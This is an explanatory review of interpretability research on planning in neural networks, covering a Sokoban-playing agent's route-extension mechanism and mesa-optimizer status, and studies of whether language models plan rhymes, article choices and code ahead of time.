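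The network partly makes up for the missing order with two sets of channels. Short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels cover steps from about 10 to 50. Suppose one box will soon move right from a square and another will later move down from it. The short-term "right" channel and the long-term "down" channel can both be active there, because the long-term channels don't take part in the competition between directions.

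Until the agent pushes right, the short-term "right" channel keeps the switch j for short-term "down" close to zero. After that push, the inhibition ends, the switch opens, and the plan to push down moves from the long-term channel to the short-term one. The researchers measured this transfer by averaging over many squares where it happened.

Two time ranges give much less information about order than a full schedule would. If a box were due to be pushed off the same square in two different directions at two distant times, the long-term channels could hold both pushes, but the published account describes nothing that would show which came first. The agent's switching between boxes, which is also unexplained, depends on order too. The network may compensate by processing the board again before every move and correcting its plan as boxes leave the squares they were blocking.

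However, the map doesn't compress space, since every square keeps its own entry. A reader of *Pacing outside the box*, a 2024 post about the earlier study, asked whether the agent could skip strategically irrelevant steps and plan only from one decision to the next. The extension kernels suggest that it can't, since they advance one square at a time. This also fits Bush and colleagues' finding that longer corridors required more thinking steps. By contrast, the rooms in the four-room building shortened the plan.

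For a level with a single box, this process is close to the literal search in the path-finding transformers, with squares as the vertices. With four boxes, it is less similar, because the network plans routes through squares and largely leaves out the combinations of positions that make Sokoban hard. Its candidates are therefore compressed in the way that Kees and janus suggested for partial plans, although they are much easier to recognise than the unfamiliar concepts the essay warned about.

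### Whether the network has an objective

Growing routes and dropping the ones that fail counts as search. To be a mesa-optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define it, the network would also have to represent an objective explicitly.

*Pacing outside the box* presented the Sokoban agent as the first clear-cut mesa-optimizer available for study. One commenter asked whether extra thinking time only helped the agent extract more complex features from the current board. Later work on the network's weights largely answers this question by showing that extra passes extend routes, prune them and resolve conflicts between them.

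The objective is harder to establish. An earlier version of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* states that the network settles the existence of agentic mesa-optimizers "in the affirmative", and cites a learned value function in the path channels as evidence. It argues that activation strength behaves like a value because it spreads along a route, obstacles reduce it, and the network chooses the route with the strongest activation.

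If strength is a value, it should be lower for a longer route to the same target, because training deducted 0.1 points for every step. The researchers tested this on a level with two routes, one of 13 squares and one of seven. They started the network with activations that encoded all but the last two squares of each route. The longer route won, because the straight kernels had given it a stronger activation when it reached the target. When the longer route lacked three squares instead of two, the shorter one won.

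The network therefore ends up with shorter routes because they normally connect first, just as water spreading through a maze first reaches the exit by the shortest path, and not because it scores them higher. A separate output does predict future reward, and the researchers suspect that it works by counting the active squares in the path channels, but this output doesn't choose the route.

The earlier version treats the missing step penalty as a harmless difference between the learned objective and the training reward. But the network may instead have no objective for route length, only a process that tends to favour short routes. The experiment fits both descriptions. The activations do measure a narrow kind of value, which is whether a route is possible and whether it connects.

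Later descriptions are more cautious. The published abstract refers to a "planning-like algorithm" and to "part of" a transition model. In their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues still call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, but claim to have found only "sort of a value function". They define search as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. The network's choice in the level with two equal routes meets that definition only loosely, because the stronger route won, and it needn't have been the better one.

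*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, from the same line of research, describes a simpler network trained on mazes with exactly one path between any two points. The network spreads positive values from the start and the goal, and negative values from the dead ends, until only the path remains positive. The post calls even this simple network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but adds that its range of goals is too limited to reveal much about more capable systems.

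The Sokoban network is a better example because it has to choose between routes and coordinate several boxes, but its range of goals is still narrow. It can pursue targets anywhere on the board, but it does so because certain kernels start a route wherever the picture shows a target. If the network has an objective, part of it lies in those kernels. Retargeting its search, in Wentworth's sense, would probably mean changing what those kernels respond to while leaving the extension kernels as they are.

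## Whether language models plan with words and concepts

The Sokoban agent's targets are marked on the board, but a language model writing a rhyming couplet has to choose its own target because the prompt doesn't fix which word will end the second line. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) per forward pass. It might choose the rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, which researchers call improvisation, or choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

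### A rabbit before the line begins

Researchers at Anthropic looked for such a target in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model the company released in 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers separated the model's activations into features with a cross-layer transcoder, a simpler replacement for part of the network, much like the one Lin and colleagues trained for chess. Anthropic's transcoder had 30 million features.

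*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, because "like a starving" fits "rabbit" but not "habit".

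In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the researchers' chosen word 70% of the time after they added a feature for it. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) regards a different test as the sharpest evidence. The researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green", trying this edit at one position in the text at a time. The edit affected the final word only when they made it at the line break, several words before the rhyme.

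The Anthropic researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. The model and the transcoder are private, so outsiders can't easily check, and later studies have used models with public weights.

### When a future word counts as a plan

Many earlier studies took it as evidence of planning that a probe could predict a later word from a model's activations. Hanna and Ameisen, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that this isn't enough. A probe could easily predict the later outputs of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but counting needs no plan. They therefore set two conditions:

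- **Forward planning:** the model has an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular word or concept later than the next token.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to write words that prepare for it.

For example, a model completing "The capital of Texas" might already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin". That would be forward planning only, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so "Austin" wouldn't affect the words before it. Despite their names, the two conditions are unrelated to searching forward from a start or backward from a goal, as the Sokoban agent does when it extends routes from boxes and targets.

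### Choosing "an" for an accountant

The simplest case of backward planning involves a single word. Hanna and Ameisen wrote prompts in which the next word has two possible forms, and the right one depends on the word after it. They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters.

| Task | What the prompt leads up to | Planned word | Word that has to fit it |
|---|---|---|---|
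| a/an | The job of a person who looks after financial records | accountant | "an" |
| is/are | The number of dogs remaining after four out of five have gone | 1 | "is" |
| el/la | The Spanish name of a sea creature with eight tentacles | pulpo (octopus) | "el" |

All five models chose "a" correctly in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Only the largest did as well on "an", which is rarer in English, and the two smallest never chose it. The smaller models sometimes fail even when they can compute the planned word. On the is/are task, they could compute the number but still produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

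In the accountant example, the 14-billion-parameter model has features for accountants that are active at the prompt's last word, "is", and that activate features for saying "an". Removing the planning features made the models less likely to choose "an" where they had correctly chosen it before. Multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely where the models had wrongly not chosen it, and multiplying random features didn't help. Neither edit made much difference when the right word was "a", probably because the models choose "a" by default and use the planned word only to switch to "an".

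The edits also worked on the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, which often fail the task. When these models failed on "an", far fewer planning features were active than when they succeeded. These models seem to have the mechanism, but it doesn't activate reliably.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the accountant features favour "an" directly because the two words often occur together. When they froze the model's other features and edited only the planning features, the effects were much weaker, and strengthening the planning features hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence therefore passes through intermediate features, such as those for saying "a" or "an". The example "there is 1 dog left" hardly fits another possible explanation, that a model might treat "an accountant" as one long word.

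The Spanish task worked less well. The choice between "el" and "la" depends on the noun's grammatical gender, but the planning features in this task responded to the planned word in English, which has no grammatical gender. If the model plans with a language-independent concept of an octopus, its code may leave out the gender needed to choose the next word, as the four-room code left out the key.

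### Rhymes chosen ahead, lines barely shaped

Writing a couplet requires planning further ahead, since several words come before the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen models 985 first lines and had them write the second. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, or about 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

The model usually starts the second line with little preparation for the rhyme. Partway through, features that detect the approaching end of the line become active and cause the model to attend to the end of the first line. It copies the rhyme sound from there, which makes a word that fits more likely.

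To test for forward planning, the researchers weakened the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another. The largest models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the researchers' definition of forward planning.

To test for backward planning, the researchers checked whether the earlier words of the new line prepared for the new rhyme. Suppose the edit changes the target from "-ick" to "-ain" and the model writes a new line ending in "rain". If the line leads up to "rain", its earlier words should make an "-ain" word easier to produce than the original line's earlier words do. The researchers removed the last word from both lines and had the model fill it in with the edit still applied. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often after either beginning. The edit had changed the earlier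 words, but the new ones prepared for the rhyme no better than the originals.

The models showed some signs of shorter plans. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word such as "night" was active in the largest model before it wrote "in the night". When the researchers activated such features midway through children's stories, the models, especially the larger ones, sometimes wrote whole phrases that fitted the word. The results depended heavily on how strongly the researchers activated the features, and few outputs contained the word, made sense and adapted the surrounding phrase all at once.

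### The same question in 23 models

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, and called implicit planning a universal mechanism.

They wrote no feature dictionary. Instead they had another model produce 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight". To steer from "-ick" to "-ain", they computed

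steering vector = 1.5 × (average activations for "-ain" lines − average activations for "-ick" lines)

and added it at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. For each model they used the layer and position where steering worked best. The models then usually produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the correct one without steering.

In one couplet, the first line ends in "a bird's wing" and Gemma2 9B continues "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it writes "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To measure how well the earlier words in a line prepare for its rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then asked the model to complete the rest. Even without the first line, "light" is a likely ending for "bathed in a golden". In every model, completions of the original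 second lines fell in the right rhyme family more often than chance. Completions of the steered lines fell in the new family at a similar rate.

A shared topic could produce some of this effect without a plan. Lines that end in "-ight" may often be about the night, so a steering vector averaged over them could carry the topic as well as the sound. A shared topic is a harder way to explain the second task, in which the researchers steered models at the question mark from one answer to another, for example from "eye" to "heart". All 23 models shifted from "an" towards "a" before they wrote the new answer, which agrees with the accountant result and extends it to smaller models.

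### Where the model keeps the rhyme

If a model chooses a rhyme before it starts the second line, its activations should encode that choice somewhere other than at the first line's rhyme word. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested this on 14 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could predict the upcoming rhyme from the activations at the line break, generally more accurately in larger models. On ordinary prose, similar probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did.

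They then used activation patching, copying activations from a run on a prompt whose first line ends in "fear" into a run on a prompt whose first line ends in "fright". A successful patch makes the model write a line that rhymes with "fear", such as "and hoped that someone would appear". The table gives the share of lines that switched to the other rhyme when the researchers patched one position in every layer.

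| Model | Patched at the first line's last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the rhyme information at the line break. The information moves there from the last word around layer 30, mostly through five attention heads. Probes also found information at the line break in the other 13 models, but those models barely used it. Each figure comes from 100 lines based on five pairs of prompts, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the rest is far too large for the small number of prompts to explain.

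Jacopin tried to reproduce the Anthropic experiment in four smaller models, with up to 2.6 billion parameters, using public transcoders. Adding a word's feature at the line break usually had a strong effect, but on the wrong word. In Gemma 2 2B, the added word became the *first* word of the new line in 703 of 720 cases. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which keeps the original rhyme.

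These transcoders might have missed the features that hold a plan, so Jacopin also replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem that needed a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be chance. This test used only Gemma 2 2B. The Claude finding concerned a much larger model, and Jacopin takes this result as a limit on how far that finding extends, not as a refutation of it.

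### Why the studies disagree

The results disagree partly because the studies tested different models. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break had a clear effect in only two models, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui also found Gemma3 27B to be an exception, and Jacopin's negative result comes from a smaller relative of Gemma2 9B. Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore isn't the only model that uses the line break, but most open models don't seem to. Size alone can't explain the difference, since Gemma2 9B uses the line break and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model doesn't.

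The definitions differ too. Maar and colleagues count a successful edit at the last word of the first line as evidence of forward planning. But that word specifies the rhyme. If an edit changes the model's representation of "fright" into one of "fear", even a model that doesn't plan will attend to that word later and rhyme with "fear". Such an edit resembles changing the prompt, so its success alone doesn't show that the model had chosen anything in advance. An effect from editing the line break is stronger evidence, because the line break doesn't specify a rhyme.

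A model that keeps consulting the first line could still prepare for its rhyme, so the words in between matter more than the position. Maar and colleagues disagree more sharply with Hanna and Ameisen about whether the second line leads up to the rhyme, even though both groups tested Qwen3 models. Their different measures probably explain much of this disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering while the model filled in the last word, so the model had strong information about the rhyme regardless of the preceding words. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes weak preparation easier to detect. They also compared their results with chance, which is easier to beat than the original line.

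Both results would make sense if open models prepare for a rhyme mostly over the last few words. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that read the rhyme information throughout the second line but usually affect the output only towards its end. In four examples, copying those heads' activations from a steered run recovered 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the next word. The Qwen models' features for phrases like "in the night" have a similarly short range. The edits to Claude 3.5 Haiku seem to change more of the line, but that evidence comes from fewer examples.

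None of these studies shows conclusively what the strongest models of late 2026 do. Hanna and Ameisen found that both kinds of planning increase with model size and that forward planning develops first. They also suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage preparation, because it supplies the correct previous words even when the model would have written the wrong ones. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own text, so it is penalized more for a badly prepared line. If they are right, newer models with much more reinforcement learning may plan further ahead than the models tested here.

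### Targets in computer code

In code, a model might plan toward a different kind of target, such as a function call that earlier lines have to set up. Nainani, Watts and colleagues, in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, built a procedure that looks for features pointing to a later token and then suppresses them. It counts a case as planning only if suppressing the features removes the later token and changes both the next token and at least one other token on the way. It discards cases where the output becomes nonsense or the later token already appears in the prompt.

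By this standard, Gemma-2-2B improvises the carrot couplet. It ends its line with "a crunchy habit", but the features for "habit" influence the output only immediately before that word. This fits Jacopin's results for the same model. On 60 programming tasks the model could solve, the procedure labelled 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and it couldn't classify the other 36.

In one task, the model has to write a program that forms the largest number from a list of digits. A feature for "sort" is active before the model writes the name of the list, and suppressing it makes the model write a program that never sorts the digits and fails. The feature seems to act as a partial plan, since "sort the digits first" leaves most of the program unspecified.

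Another example is less convincing. The model has to compute tetrahedral numbers with the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, and the procedure traces a plan for the "2" back to the word "find" near the start of the prompt. In these models, the activations at a word can depend only on that word and earlier ones, and the prompt specifies what to compute only after "find", so the feature there can't contain a plan for this formula. Suppressing that feature may instead disturb something general that the model needs later, which would satisfy the procedure's conditions without any planning.

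### What a model keeps while moving objects

A planned word is a single target, but in a task with many steps, a model also has to keep track of the situation. The theory of state abstraction predicts which facts it can drop. *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) tested this with a text-based puzzle. The prompt describes a row of containers, the objects in them, and the goal arrangement. The model moves left or right and picks up or puts down objects until they are in that arrangement.

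In one example, the agent stands at a basket that holds a creature and a letter, and only the creature should stay. Further along the row, a key has to come out of one container and a beer has to move to another. The researchers sorted the facts by how much a planner could do with them:

| What the code preserves | Facts it needs in this puzzle |
|---|---|
| How every action changes the situation | The contents of every container, now and at the end, and what the agent holds |
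| The long-term value of every action | What is nearby, what the agent holds, and which containers to visit in which order |
| The best action only | Pick up the letter, here |

None of these levels includes the containers' names, because neither the rules nor the goal depends on them. Each level needs different facts, so probes can tell the levels apart. Li and colleagues point out that this isn't possible in Othello, because the list of legal moves already reveals most of the board.

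They trained probes on the activations from which the model produces its next action, and scored each one as

recovery rate = (probe's score − random guesser's score) ÷ (1 − random guesser's score)

so a probe that scores 0.8 where guessing gets 0.2 has a recovery rate of 75%. Before further training, Llama2-13b solved 3% of the puzzles and Mistral solved 2%. Training them on the task raised this to 88% and 92%.

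In the trained models, the probes recovered the next object and its direction well. They also recovered, less consistently, many of the facts needed to value each action, including the order of containers to visit. They recovered little about the contents of distant containers. Training on the task raised the scores for the agent's location, the next direction and the containers to visit by roughly 40 to 70 percentage points, but it raised the scores for container names and contents by less than 5. When the researchers changed the puzzle so that a previously irrelevant fact mattered to the goal, the trained model began to represent it.

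The models therefore seem to act from a compressed state organised around the goal, but they also retain other information. Probes on the activations at the words for the objects in the prompt recovered the objects' locations with a score of about 95%. A transformer can look back at those words, so it depends less than MuZero on packing everything into one state. It is also unsurprising that the best action is easy to decode from the activations just before the model produces it.

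The order of containers to visit is more interesting, because it covers several future steps in abstract form. If the model uses this list to choose its next move, it has something like the Sokoban agent's plan. But Li and colleagues only read the list and didn't edit it to see whether the model's moves changed. The model might instead work out each stop from the prompt when it gets there, even if the later stops can already be read from the information it has gathered.

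Later work raises a similar doubt about whether models use what they represent. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) cites one study in which a longer prompt suddenly reorganised a model's internal representations, and another that argued the model may be unable to use such representations in later predictions.

This is easier to test when the states are kept outside the network. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) describes programs that turn an agent's experience into a short list of facts, such as its location, the places it has searched and what it carries. Hiding groups of these facts lowered the agent's success rate by up to 36.1 percentage points. This shows that the agent used the facts, but it isn't evidence about the activations inside the language model.

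### Candidates without a comparison

A planned word is a heavily compressed goal. If a line has six words before its rhyme and the model could choose among 1,000 words for each, there are 10¹⁸ possible lines ending in "rabbit", and one feature represents all of them. The rhyme sound is even more compressed, because it also covers lines ending in "habit". This is close to what Kees and janus meant by working with constraints instead of complete solutions.

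Search also needs candidates and a way to evaluate them. Claude 3.5 Haiku had two candidates active at once, and suppressing one led the model to use the other. Nainani and colleagues found something similar in the version of Gemma-2-2B without instruction training. On the tetrahedral task, it had features for both "2" and a minus sign, used the minus sign, and got the formula wrong. Suppressing the minus sign feature produced the right formula.

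Neither case shows that the model evaluates what each candidate would lead to. It could select "rabbit" because the word rhymes and goes with carrots, without evaluating possible lines that end in it. The strongest association would then determine the target, which would shape the line. In the terms used for the chess network, this would be look-ahead guided by a heuristic, which falls short of search.

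The evidence that models pass through intermediate abstract states is also limited. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it represents Texas before answering Austin. When Anthropic researchers replaced that representation with one of California, it answered Sacramento. Hanna and Ameisen report that a much smaller Gemma model handles such questions in a similar way. These models do chain concepts within a forward pass, but each step has one right answer, so they have no courses of action to compare.

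Researchers could test whether a model compares candidate rhymes by making one harder to lead up to while keeping it just as good a rhyme. For example, the prompt could forbid the word "like", which Claude 3.5 Haiku used in its line ending in "rabbit" but not in its line ending in "habit". The ban has nothing to do with rabbits, so if it weakened the "rabbit" features relative to the "habit" features at the line break, that would suggest the model had anticipated the line each word would need. None of these studies tried this.
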